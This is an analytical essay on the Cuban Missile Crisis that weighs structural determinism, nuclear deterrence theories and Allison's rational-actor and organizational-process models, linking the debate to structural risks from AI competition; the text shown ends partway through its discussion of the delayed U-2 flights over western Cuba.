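# The Cuban Missile Crisis and the limits of structural determinism: routines, leaders' choices and lessons for AI emergencies

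## The crisis of October 1962 and the meaning of structural determinism

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviets had secretly shipped to Cuba. The two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time in the Cold War, and then reached a settlement. Scholars have argued ever since about why. Some emphasize the choices of the leaders, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, while others emphasize structure, meaning the features of a situation that influence any decision-maker in it, such as the balance of weapons, geography and incentives. Structural determinism is the claim that structure determines the outcome, so that different leaders or organizations would have reached the same result. The same dispute now occurs in the study of artificial intelligence, where some researchers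 attribute much of the danger to competition among companies and states, more than to any one actor's malice or mistakes.

### From the photographs to the end of the blockade

The United States backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and the Kennedy administration was still planning covert action against Fidel Castro's government in 1962. According to the US State Department's Office of the Historian, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, Khrushchev and Castro secretly agreed that July to station Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter another invasion. Soviet officials denied the plan, even after Washington had proof.

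The proof came from a U-2 spy plane, which photographed missile sites under construction on 14 October. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and Kennedy saw the pictures on the morning of 16 October. He assembled a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), which argued in secret for most of a week. Coleman's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* describes a group that leaned at first towards a military strike and then saw its drawbacks. The commanders could not promise to destroy every missile before the Soviets fired some. The CIA was not sure it had found all the sites, and it had not. A surprise attack also looked uncomfortably like Pearl Harbor. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, and George Anderson, the head of the Navy, still pressed for force.

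By 21 October Kennedy had settled on a naval blockade to stop further weapons shipments and give Moscow time to back down. Washington called it a quarantine because a blockade legally assumed a state of war. Kennedy announced it on television on the evening of 22 October. He added, in a passage reprinted in *Prologue*, the magazine of the US National Archives, that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself.

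Some Soviet ships turned back. The US Navy stopped others, found no offensive weapons aboard and let them through. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled most American nuclear weapons, went to DEFCON 2, the last alert level before war, and kept an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air around the clock. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy, offering in effect to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. A second message on 27 October also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day, a Soviet-commanded battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

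Kennedy answered the first letter and left the second aside in public. His brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the Jupiters soon, provided this was not part of any public deal. On 28 October Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would dismantle the missiles and ship them home.

The danger did not end that Sunday. Coleman recounts that on 29 October Cuba still had 42 medium-range missiles, of which American intelligence had spotted 33, and about 42,000 Soviet troops, roughly twice the American estimate. Castro, furious that Khrushchev had settled without consulting him, refused to admit inspectors. The American and Soviet governments also disagreed about whether the "offensive" arms in the bargain included the Soviet IL-28 bombers on the island, old aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs. The Strategic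 Air Command reached peak readiness only on 4 November. The Soviets agreed to remove the bombers, and Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November. The Jupiters left Turkey the following April.

Much of what historians know about the American side comes from a recording system that Kennedy had secretly installed in the White House that summer, which captured many of the ExComm's arguments. For Moscow and Havana, historians depend on Soviet documents that emerged decades later. For all three capitals, they also use memoirs and recollections from participants who already knew how the crisis had ended, such as the former Kennedy aides at the 2002 Havana conference that Peter Kornbluh describes.

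### Three claims about structure

The claim that structure explains an outcome like this one can mean at least three things. They are easier to tell apart if we imagine rerunning October 1962 several times with the same missiles, geography and alliances, but with a different president, a different premier and different staffs each time.

Structural determinism proper holds that structure fixes the outcome, so every rerun of the crisis would end the same way. One rerun with a different ending would refute it. A more cautious view is that structure makes an outcome likely whoever decides. Most reruns would then end alike, and changing the people would barely change the odds, though an unusual leader or a stroke of luck would occasionally produce an exception. A single exception is only weak evidence against this view. A critic would need a run of cases, or good evidence that a different person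 would have greatly changed the odds in this one. The most modest view is that structure only limits the options. Khrushchev could not easily defend an island ninety miles from Florida by conventional means, and Kennedy could not easily ignore offensive weapons there after publicly warning against them. Within such limits, the reruns might end in a quiet trade or in a war, depending greatly on who decides.

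The political scientist Robert Jervis illustrated the middle position with a room on fire, where everyone runs, almost regardless of personality. The political science site Good Authority repeats the example in an article that also draws on Fred Greenstein, a scholar of the presidency, who thought the useful question was under what circumstances leaders matter. Jervis's example fits a situation with one obvious response. Kennedy's advisers, however, all studied the same photographs and variously favored an air strike, an invasion, a stern warning or a blockade, and many of them changed their minds during the week. This is some evidence that the situation did not dictate the American response, but it does not by itself show that different responses would have led to different outcomes.

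Few serious writers on structure claim that it determines the outcome of a particular crisis. Even Kenneth Waltz did not, though his account of structure still predominates in the study of international relations, as Donnelly (2023) observes in *Structural Theory*. Waltz started from anarchy, the absence of any central authority with a monopoly of legitimate force. Under anarchy, states must look after their own security, and the steps each takes to protect itself alarm the others, so rivalry persists even among states that want only safety. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) used structure to explain why war keeps recurring over the centuries, but he held that explaining any given war requires looking at "the situations, the characters, and the interactions of states". He compared his theory to a theory of markets, which can describe the pressures on firms without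 predicting what each firm will do.

Two years earlier, Waltz had put it more bluntly in a reply to his critics: "Structures shape and shove. They do not determine behaviours and outcomes" (quoted in Bradshaw, 2019, *Have Waltz's Critics Misunderstood His Theory of International Politics?*). He sometimes claimed that structure does more than limit options. In the 1988 article, he argued that a world with only two great powers rewards caution, and that the United States and the Soviet Union, both "famed for impulsive behavior", had nonetheless been wary and forbearing in every crucial case. This argument, which covers October 1962, is about how leaders are likely to act, whoever they are.

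Scholars of technology have had much the same argument. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, recalled in a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that his graduate department had dismissed technological determinism as a straw man. He thought his teachers were rejecting too much of the idea. In his version, technology only opens a door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". His favourite example is Japan, whose rulers suppressed the making of firearms for roughly two hundred years, until the arrival of American steamships in 1853 ended the policy. Japan's rulers had a real choice, but structural pressure limited how long they could keep to it. Even if no society can resist such pressure for centuries, its leaders may still have considerable room to decide what happens in a given fortnight.

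### Zwetsloot and Dafoe on AI

Dafoe had already applied this way of thinking to AI policy. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of sorting the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways that nobody intended. Both categories draw attention to the person or system that directly caused the harm, which is often only the last link in a much longer causal chain. They asked readers to also consider "the environment and incentives" in which people build and use the technology, and described how the technology and its environment affect each other.

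AI can change the structure that states face. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Deterrence depends on it, because a state that is certain to suffer retaliation has little reason to strike. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing its forces in a first strike and feel pressed to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

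Structure also shapes how people build AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

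Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew from cases like these the claim that matters most for 1962, that in many situations "the level of risk would basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently. They compared such a situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Whittlestone and a co-author explain in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that many different people could start the avalanche, so stopping one of them achieves little, and stopping all of them is probably very hard. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On a prominent but still disputed reading, its interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization and so contributed to a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions.

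Some later versions of the idea are stricter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its authors, defines structural risks as harms from the interplay of several people, organizations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. It leaves these risks out of scope because they often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply alone. No historical case could count against this definition, since a harm that one person could have averted falls outside it. The 2019 claim is more interesting because it describes how the world usually works and so can be tested against historical cases. It also has many adherents. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272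 experts, expects market pressure to push firms into releasing models even when they understand internally that outsized harm is probable. That is an opinion about incentives, and nobody has yet measured how much one firm's refusal would change.

### What a counter-case must show

October 1962 may be an exception to the claim that changing one agent's behaviour often leaves the level of risk unchanged. If Kennedy had taken the advice of LeMay and Anderson, American aircraft would have bombed Soviet missile crews, and an invasion might have followed. The invaders would have faced an army about twice the size Washington expected, equipped with short-range missiles, some of which could carry nuclear warheads. It is hard to believe that the risk would have been about the same. The avalanche comparison also fits Kennedy awkwardly, because a president who can order or withhold an attack has more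 influence over the outcome than one hiker among hundreds. It better describes the pilots, ship captains and battery commanders on both sides, any of whom might have started shooting.

Dafoe allows for such exceptions. In the same 2025 interview, he said that in crises "a lot depends" on the behaviour, ideas and character of key individuals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of "many situations", so a single exception would not overturn their claim. It would refute only the view that structure fixes every outcome, which they do not hold. The exception would be useful for showing the conditions under which one decision, or one organization's way of working, can greatly change the risk.

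A counter-case to structural determinism requires strong pressure towards war, an outcome other than war, and a choice or routine that prevented war. The outcome is the easiest to establish, since the two countries did not go to war.

Showing what made the difference is much harder, because it requires comparing what happened with an alternative that did not. The alternative must have been open to the people in the room, and there must be good reason to think it would have ended in war. Another person in the same post must also have been someone who might well have chosen it, or else the situation determined the choice. The political scientist Graham Allison explained government conduct in the crisis partly through the fixed procedures of large organizations and partly through bargaining among officials, and either could have changed the outcome without any leader intending it. Luck could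 have changed it too, and a lucky escape would be no credit to anyone's judgement. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study events close up tend to conclude that individuals and their ideas matter, while those who study long stretches of history tend to find structure. Hours of tape from one set of meetings are very close-up evidence, so an account based on them has to allow for a bias towards individual choice.

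The claim that there was pressure towards war needs evidence from before anyone knew how the crisis would end, and the American record contains a good deal of it. Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in *A Chronology of Events*, list Kennedy's public warnings of 4 and 13 September and a Senate resolution of 20 September, passed by 86 votes to 1, that approved the use of force against Cuba if necessary. By the end of September the Air Force had a plan for an air attack ahead of an invasion, with preparations due by 20 October. On 2 October the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, named the arrival of Soviet-bloc offensive weapons in Cuba as one of six circumstances that might require military action. Congressional elections were due in early November, and Republicans had made Cuba an issue. But according to the same chronology, McNamara also told the Atlantic commander on 1 October to be ready for a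 blockade, so the preparations were not only for an attack.

Structural pressures also pushed toward peace. Both governments had nuclear weapons, and both leaders knew roughly how destructive a war would be. If fear of retaliation would have stopped any president and any premier, then the structure made peace the likely outcome all along, and October 1962 is not a counterexample to structural determinism.

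## The view that nuclear weapons made both sides hold back

Those who think fear would have stopped any president and any premier usually rely on the nuclear revolution thesis, which holds that major war between nuclear powers is irrational, and therefore rare, because each side is vulnerable to the other's nuclear retaliation. Waltz wrote in his 1988 article that the probability of such a war "approaches zero". Jervis developed the thesis most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), arguing that winning on the battlefield no longer protects a country, since the losing side can still destroy the winner's cities. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, called the effect "existential deterrence" in "The Bishops and the Bomb" (The New York Review of Books, June 1983). He thought the weapons deter simply by existing, whatever doctrine either government adopts,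 because nobody can know where a nuclear war would stop once it began.

On this view, each side in October 1962 could expect retaliation that it could not bear, both leaders knew this, and each therefore looked for a way out before the confrontation became a war. The argument does not depend on who the leaders were, as long as they had an ordinary wish to survive. If its premises are true, nearly all reruns of the crisis under other leaders would have ended in peace.

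### What each side could expect

There is good evidence that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both afraid. On the evening of 16 October, Kennedy said of the Soviets, "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." After the crisis he told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, quote both remarks to argue against the idea that a larger arsenal gives a president confidence. In his private letter of 26 October, Khrushchev drew on the two wars he had taken part in to tell Kennedy that if war broke out "it would not be in our power to contain or stop it".

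Their forces were very unequal. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counted the weapons available to each side in October and November 1962:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Total nuclear stockpile | about 26,400 | about 3,300 |
| Intercontinental missiles | up to 182 | about 42 |
| Warheads on submarine-launched missiles | 112 | none |
| Regional weapons for a war in Europe | about 500 | slightly more |

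In a full-scale attack the United States could have used about 3,500 weapons, most of them carried by long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had about 160 long-range bombers, which would have had to get past North American air defences, including nuclear-armed interceptors. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov later said that Khrushchev and his advisers knew they were outnumbered in strategic weapons by roughly 17 to 1.

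The economist Thomas Schelling argued that equal numbers of weapons matter less than whether either side could, by attacking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. In 1962 the Soviet Union's ability to strike back was not clearly secure. An American first strike might have destroyed most of the weapons that could reach the United States, although nobody could have promised Kennedy that it would destroy them all. Norris puts the number of operational missiles in Cuba on 28 October at six to eight, and Washington was within their range. A single one-megaton warhead on an American city would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. The first premise therefore holds if losing a few cities counts as unbearable, as it evidently did for Kennedy, but it is doubtful if it requires the certain destruction of American society.

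The second premise also needs a qualification. McNamara and other officials did not believe that the nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*, 158 were there by the time of the blockade, nearly 100 of them for short-range weapons. Warheads that Kennedy did not know about could not have made him more cautious. If structure restrained him, it did so through his beliefs about it, and leaders facing the same structure can hold different beliefs.

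### Model I and the six options

The view that fear of nuclear war made both sides hold back assumes that governments weigh the consequences of their actions. Allison (1968) set out this assumption as Model I in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and later writers call it the rational-actor model. An analyst using it treats the nation as one decision-maker with one consistent set of goals. The nation lists its options, estimates the consequences of each and picks the one that best serves its goals. Deterrence works in this model because the nation becomes less likely to choose an option when the expected harm to itself rises or the chance of success falls.

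Allison thought most analysts reasoned this way without noticing. As an example, he used the model to explain why the United States chose the blockade from six options.

Kennedy could have done nothing, on the argument that the United States had long been within range of Soviet missiles and that overreacting might have been the greater danger. Allison's summary records no reply to this argument, although Kennedy's public warnings in September had made inaction very damaging for him. Diplomacy had more obvious drawbacks. The Soviet Union could veto any action by the UN Security Council, and the missiles would become operational while the diplomats argued. A secret ultimatum might have given Khrushchev the initiative or a demand that no great power could accept. Castro was the wrong person to approach with a secret offer to break with Moscow, because Soviet troops controlled the missiles.

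An invasion would have removed Castro as well as the missiles, but it would have set American soldiers against Soviet troops and invited an equivalent Soviet move against Berlin. An air strike might have missed some of the missiles, though it seemed cleaner than an invasion. Destroying the Soviet and Cuban means of retaliation on the island would have taken at least 500 sorties and killed Soviet personnel. In Allison's summary, the Soviet Union would very probably have responded by attacking Berlin or Turkey.

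The blockade had serious faults too. It did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba, it might have provoked a Soviet blockade of Berlin, and the US Navy would have had to fire first if Soviet ships refused to stop. But it had advantages over the other options. It let Kennedy show firmness without a sudden attack, and it left the next move to Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. Any fighting would begin at sea in the Caribbean, where the United States was strongest. Kennedy could also build up conventional forces in Florida and threaten further steps short of nuclear war.

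Allison's Model I analyst concludes that the blockade was the "only real option", which is a stronger claim than the arguments justify. Model I analysts start from what a nation did and infer the goals that would make it the best choice. If Kennedy had ordered the air strike, an analyst could have made it look just as rational by citing the need to destroy the missiles before they were ready. A good Model I explanation of the blockade is therefore weak evidence that another president would have chosen it.

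### How likely retaliation must be

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why believers in the nuclear revolution expect almost any leader to reject an air strike. Suppose that a strike without nuclear retaliation is worth 100 points to the United States, and that the blockade, being slower and less certain, is worth 60. Nuclear retaliation would cost 9,900 points. If p is the probability that the strike leads to retaliation, the strike is worth:

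100(1 − p) − 9,900p = 100 − 10,000p

This exceeds 60 only if p is below 0.4 per cent. A president who thought the chance of retaliation was one in a hundred should therefore choose the blockade. If retaliation meant a loss of only 900 points, the threshold would rise to 4 per cent.

The blockade also carried some risk of nuclear war. If that risk were 1 per cent, the blockade would be worth about −40 points, and the strike would be the better choice as long as its risk was below about 1.4 per cent. Kennedy would then have needed advisers who could tell a 1 per cent risk from a 1.4 per cent one, and nobody in the ExComm could have estimated the odds that precisely.

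The arithmetic makes caution more likely but does not guarantee it. An adviser who put the chance of Soviet retaliation at one in a thousand could agree with the others about how terrible nuclear war would be and still recommend the strike. Consistent with this, *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), which traces the reasoning of leading ExComm members, finds that the feasibility of an opponent's nuclear retaliation is a crucial predictor of policy choices. But Kennedy's advisers had to judge that feasibility for themselves, and they assessed the dangers differently.

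### Threats that leave something to chance

If a nuclear war would ruin both sides, a threat to start one is hard to believe, which makes it hard to explain how either government could put pressure on the other. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government raises the risk of a war neither side wants and stops only when its opponent gives way. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his illustration of two climbers arguing while roped together beside a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can edge closer to the drop and make the other worry about an accidental slip.

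Strategists call this kind of contest brinkmanship. The side that will tolerate less risk gives in, unless disaster comes first. The blockade fits this description because every ship the Navy stopped and every bomber the Air Force kept aloft added some chance of an unplanned clash, and Khrushchev could reduce the danger by backing down. Such risks accumulate. If each of the thirteen days from 16 to 28 October had carried an independent 1 per cent chance of war, the total chance would have been about 12 per cent. Brinkmanship theory explains why leaders retreat, but it also assumes that they sometimes will not retreat in time.

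### Whether American superiority decided the outcome

Other structural explanations start from the inequality in Norris's figures. On these accounts, Khrushchev retreated because the United States was stronger, both in nuclear weapons and in the waters and airspace around Cuba. Allison's Model I account is one of them. It rests on the assumptions that the Soviets would not dare to use nuclear weapons because doing so would destroy their state, and that American local superiority made a series of conventional threats believable. Model I can therefore support either structural view, depending on how much damage the analyst assumes a war would do.

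The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in an article, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), and then in a 2018 book that nuclear superiority helps a state in brinkmanship, because a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one. For example, if winning a crisis is worth 100 points to each side, and war would mean a loss of 900 points for the United States and 1,900 for the Soviet Union, the United States gains by standing firm up to a 10 per cent risk of war. The Soviet Union gains only up to 5 per cent, so it should back down first. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of the book, Kroenig analysed 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the superior state was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

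Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, objected in a 2019 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that such comparisons of damage mean little once both sides face catastrophe. He thought that after tens of nuclear explosions on major cities, a larger attack would hardly change the outcome. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, also reanalysed Kroenig's 2013 data and found that his result disappeared under reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model. In their analysis, the factor that mattered was an assured second-strike capability.

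Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose 2017 book Preble and Ruiz cite, found that states with a nuclear monopoly over their opponents succeeded in 16 per cent of their attempts at coercion, against 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons. This counts against the view that nuclear advantage brings leverage, though states with nuclear weapons may make harder demands. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that studies reach conflicting results because nuclear crises follow several different logics, which makes the findings depend on which cases researchers choose and how they code them.

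The participants disagreed as well. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, who attended some ExComm meetings, said of American nuclear superiority, "That's what made the Russians back off." Six other former officials, including Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, took the opposite view on the twentieth anniversary of the crisis. In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982), they wrote that none of them had "reviewed the nuclear balance for comfort", and that the decisive military element was American conventional superiority near Cuba. The best-known witnesses against the importance of nuclear superiority thus still accepted the part of the rival explanation that credits local conventional superiority.

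Their statement carries less weight than six independent recollections would. Dean Rusk, the former secretary of state, told Richard Rusk and Thomas J. Schoenbaum in an interview around 1985 that Bundy had taken the lead in drafting the statement and that separate accounts might have differed somewhat. A U.S. Department of Defense draft paper of 14 November 1962, written before the blockade ended, refers to "great local superiority backed by nuclear superiority". Some officials did count the nuclear balance as an advantage at the time, whether or not it reassured the President's closest advisers.

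Kroenig noted that most denials of nuclear superiority's importance came long after the crisis. Preble and Ruiz reply that he relied too much on advisers and too little on the ExComm tapes, which recorded Kennedy, who had to make the decisions. They are right that Kennedy's words matter more than Dillon's for explaining American restraint. But the superiority explanation is mainly about Khrushchev, whom the larger American arsenal could have frightened even if it made Kennedy feel no safer.

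Earlier historical work was more cautious. In *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985), the historian Marc Trachtenberg asked whether American superiority had played no role, a deciding role or a balancing one. He concluded that the strategic balance did matter in 1962, but that this revealed little about basic policy questions. Richard Betts studied a series of Cold War crises in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) and argued that American presidents who made nuclear threats were neither consciously bluffing nor prepared for the consequences if the threats failed. If Betts was right, neither camp should assume that leaders had decided in advance how much risk they would accept.

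### Why fear did not stop Khrushchev earlier

The two arsenals were much the same in July, when Khrushchev agreed with Castro to send the missiles, as in late October, when he backed down. The arsenals alone therefore cannot explain why he took the risk and then retreated. In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, the sociologist Andreas Glaeser calls it a scandal that the two governments went to the brink for relatively minor gains, and looks for an explanation in how institutions interacted.

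Allison's account of deterrence already contains one structural reply. A stable nuclear balance makes all-out war so unlikely that governments may regard smaller uses of force as safer, which makes limited war more probable. Khrushchev could have reasoned similarly that no American president would risk nuclear war over missiles he discovered too late. Once American forces mobilized, the danger was immediate and fear took hold. This explanation is coherent, but it makes the crisis depend on how Khrushchev estimated the American response, and another premier might have estimated it better in July and not sent the missiles.

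The superiority explanation fits Soviet conduct better than American conduct. A shortage of long-range missiles gave Khrushchev a reason both to move medium-range ones within reach of the United States and to withdraw them when challenged. An American government confident in its superiority should have conceded little, yet Kennedy gave up both the Jupiter missiles and the option of invading Cuba.

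The deployment is also relevant to a wider dispute over whether the nuclear revolution ever happened. If neither side can escape retaliation, extra weapons should bring no advantage, and rational governments should stop caring who has more. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* contrasts this prediction with two books published in 2020, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press and *The Revolution That Failed* by Brendan Green. All three scholars argue that governments kept trying to cancel out rivals' nuclear advantages and make rivals' retaliatory forces vulnerable. Khrushchev's decision looks like an early example, since putting missiles in Cuba made more sense if the balance mattered.

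Lieber and Press still accept that nuclear threats are of limited use for coercion. Their objection therefore weakens the claim that nuclear weapons ended military rivalry more than the claim that leaders with nuclear weapons avoid major war. Jervis also responded to the evidence of arms racing, arguing that the pursuit of superiority was illogical. But this response weakens the determinist case, because if governments spent decades ignoring what their situation made rational, we can be less sure that the situation would have kept any leader out of war in October 1962.

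Preble and Ruiz renewed Jervis's criticism of superiority in April 2026, but they describe nuclear crises as "intensely personal, uncertain, and contextual". They credit the peaceful outcome partly to Kennedy's willingness to overrule advisers who faced the same Soviet arsenal. Their paper therefore argues that leaders mattered even though superiority did not.

### Evidence that could separate the two structural views

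The October 1962 crisis is a poor test of whether mutual vulnerability or American nuclear superiority mattered more, because either could have led Khrushchev to retreat. Records of his deliberations would help most. Evidence that he and his colleagues discussed the 17-to-1 ratio or their exposure to an American first strike when they decided to withdraw would favour nuclear superiority, while evidence that they considered even a small nuclear exchange intolerable would favour mutual vulnerability. The order of events could also help to separate the effect of American nuclear superiority from that of local conventional superiority. A concession made after reports of an imminent invasion would point to the conventional balance, and one made after news of the bomber alert would point to the nuclear balance.

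Comparisons with other crises could help too, because the advantages did not always fall on the same side. In Berlin, the United States had the larger nuclear arsenal but the Soviet Union had more troops nearby, and later in the Cold War the two arsenals were roughly equal. If nuclear superiority decided the outcome in 1962, Soviet leaders should have given way less often as their arsenal grew, but if mutual vulnerability mattered more, both sides should have stayed about as cautious as before. Norris suspects that a crisis at parity would have been more dangerous, because two large forces on alert would have reacted to each other's precautions. If he is right, the comparison is harder to interpret, since the way the forces operated could have led to war even if both leaders were as frightened as Kennedy and Khrushchev had been.

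## The view that governments act through routines

When a president orders a nuclear alert, other people choose the runways and load the bombs. *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow, 1999), the revised edition of Allison's 1971 book, reports that Kennedy's alert raised the number of nuclear weapons that the Strategic Air Command held ready from 1,433 to 2,952 and sent bombers to 33 airfields around the United States. Officers had planned such movements long before the United States photographed missiles in Cuba.

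Model II, Allison's organizational-process model, explains what governments do mainly by this kind of planning. It describes a government's act as the output of large organizations following established routines. If the model is right, a different president with the same armed forces and intelligence agencies would have received much the same information and options, and had the same trouble getting the organizations to follow his orders.

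### How organizations produce policy

In his 1968 paper, Allison described a government as a set of loosely allied organizations, "each with a substantial life of its own". Leaders direct these organizations, but the organizations do the work, and their equipment and training limit what leaders can choose. China's leaders could decide to enter the Korean War in 1950 only because their army could reach North Korea, and its soldiers then fought the way the army had trained them. Organizations also influence decisions before leaders meet, because they raise the problem, supply the information and take the first steps.

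No leader can attend to everything, so governments divide the work. In Washington, the State Department handles diplomacy, the CIA handles intelligence and the Defense Department handles military security. Each has considerable freedom within its own area, and its members come to see problems in a similar way because they share training, information and a path to promotion. Air Force officers in the 1960s, for example, rose through years of work on the Air Force's mission, which made the organization's constant search for new manned bombers easy to predict.

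Hundreds of people can act together only if each knows what to do, so they rely on standard operating procedures, an organization's fixed rules for handling recurring kinds of task. Allison compared them to American football, in which the quarterback merely calls a play that the eleven players have already learned. An organization's repertoire is the limited set of rehearsed actions it can carry out at a given time. Routines give good results on average, but an organization that depends on them may handle an unusual case slowly or badly.

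Organizations also pursue goals differently from the single decision-maker of Model I. They mostly try to avoid certain misfortunes, such as losing money, staff or responsibilities to a rival. Kennedy's first defence budget gave the Air Force about 4 per cent more money, yet the service protested because its share of the total had fallen. When goals conflict, an organization attends to them one at a time. The unit closest to each problem deals with it by its own standards, so nobody has to settle the conflict.

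If no routine fits, an organization's members look for a solution first near the symptom and then near what they are already doing. Allison and Zelikow recount that the US Army in Vietnam could not draw its enemy into the large battles it had prepared for. It responded with huge search-and-destroy operations that used the firepower and helicopters it already had.

Organizations also try to avoid uncertainty rather than estimate the odds. They negotiate budgets and responsibilities with other agencies. They often cannot negotiate with enemies, so they prepare for a few standard scenarios. The Air Force's Tactical Air Command trained to fight enemy aircraft, although Allison thought it was more likely to be needed to support ground troops in Vietnam. He accepted that organizations learn, but thought they usually do so gradually and change dramatically only after a major crisis or failure.

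### Explaining today by yesterday

Allison derived a rule of inference from these tendencies. If a government does something today, its organizations must have been doing something only slightly different yesterday or already had a routine for it. He argued that behaviour at time *t* − 1 best explains behaviour at *t*, which is in turn the best guide to behaviour at *t* + 1.

His main illustration was Pearl Harbor, which he took from a study by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. By 7 December 1941, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning, news that Japan had changed its codes, and deciphered orders telling Japanese embassies to destroy their code machines. The FBI had also told him that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. A Model I analyst who assumed that Kimmel was honest and competent would expect to find the fleet at sea, patrol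 aircraft over the island, the warning centre staffed and the Army informed. All four predictions are wrong. The Navy did the same things on 7 December as on 6 December, and almost exactly the same as on 5 December. Model I can explain this only as incompetence or conspiracy, while Model II explains it as a peacetime routine that nobody had changed.

The example also shows why a correct forecast on an ordinary day is poor evidence for the theory behind it. A forecast that tomorrow will resemble today is correct on most days, whatever the reason. The theory faces a harder test when a leader wants an organization to do something different.

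Allison argued that leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" large organizations. He quoted Franklin Roosevelt, a former assistant secretary of the Navy, who compared trying to change the Navy to punching a feather bed. Allison and Zelikow give a later example from the 1991 Gulf War, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered reluctant commanders to hunt the mobile launchers Iraq was using to fire missiles at Israel. The military results were modest, but Cheney mainly wanted to keep Israel out of the war, and Israel stayed out. A leader may therefore get what he most wants from an organization even when it performs the task poorly.

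In his 1971 book, Allison asked whether the organizations under Kennedy in October 1962 were going to drag the country "over the nuclear cliff" (quoted in Bendor and Hammond, 1992, *Rethinking Allison's Models*). He based this fear on three American episodes, and later evidence has changed the account of each.

### The delay in photographing western Cuba

No U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October, while Soviet troops were building missile sites there. Allison traced the gap to ordinary procedure. On 9 September Communist China shot down a U-2 that the United States had lent to the Nationalist government in Taiwan. The State Department feared an international outcry if the same thing happened over Cuba. The committee that approved flights told pilots to stay mostly at the edge of Cuban airspace and to concentrate on the eastern half rather than the west, where Soviet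 anti-aircraft missiles were almost ready to fire.

Reports from the ground arrived slowly. In Allison's account, a CIA agent saw the rear of a large missile on 12 September, but the report didn't reach headquarters until 21 September, two days after the heads of US intelligence had concluded that Moscow would not send offensive missiles. Allison thought their conclusion was reasonable given the information they had. Faster reporting would have put agents in greater danger, and the staff in Florida who interviewed refugees were sorting through many false sightings.

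By early October, analysts had noticed that several reports pointed to the same area around San Cristóbal, and on 4 October the committee asked for a flight over it. The U-2 flew ten days later. Allison blamed the delay largely on a dispute between the Air Force and the CIA over whose pilots should fly. Citing speculation by intelligence officials, he added that an Air Force U-2 may have tried the flight on 9 October and lost engine power, which restarted the dispute.

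In Allison and Zelikow's account, by contrast, Kennedy settled the argument on 9 October by giving control of the flights to the Air Force, whose pilots had already trained for the task. Bad weather then kept the aircraft away until 14 October, which would explain about half of the ten days. The rest still fits Allison's picture of agencies guarding their territory, but it also fits his Model III, in which officials bargain with one another. Bendor and Hammond complain that the two models overlap considerably, and this episode shows why examples of one can be hard to tell from examples of the other.

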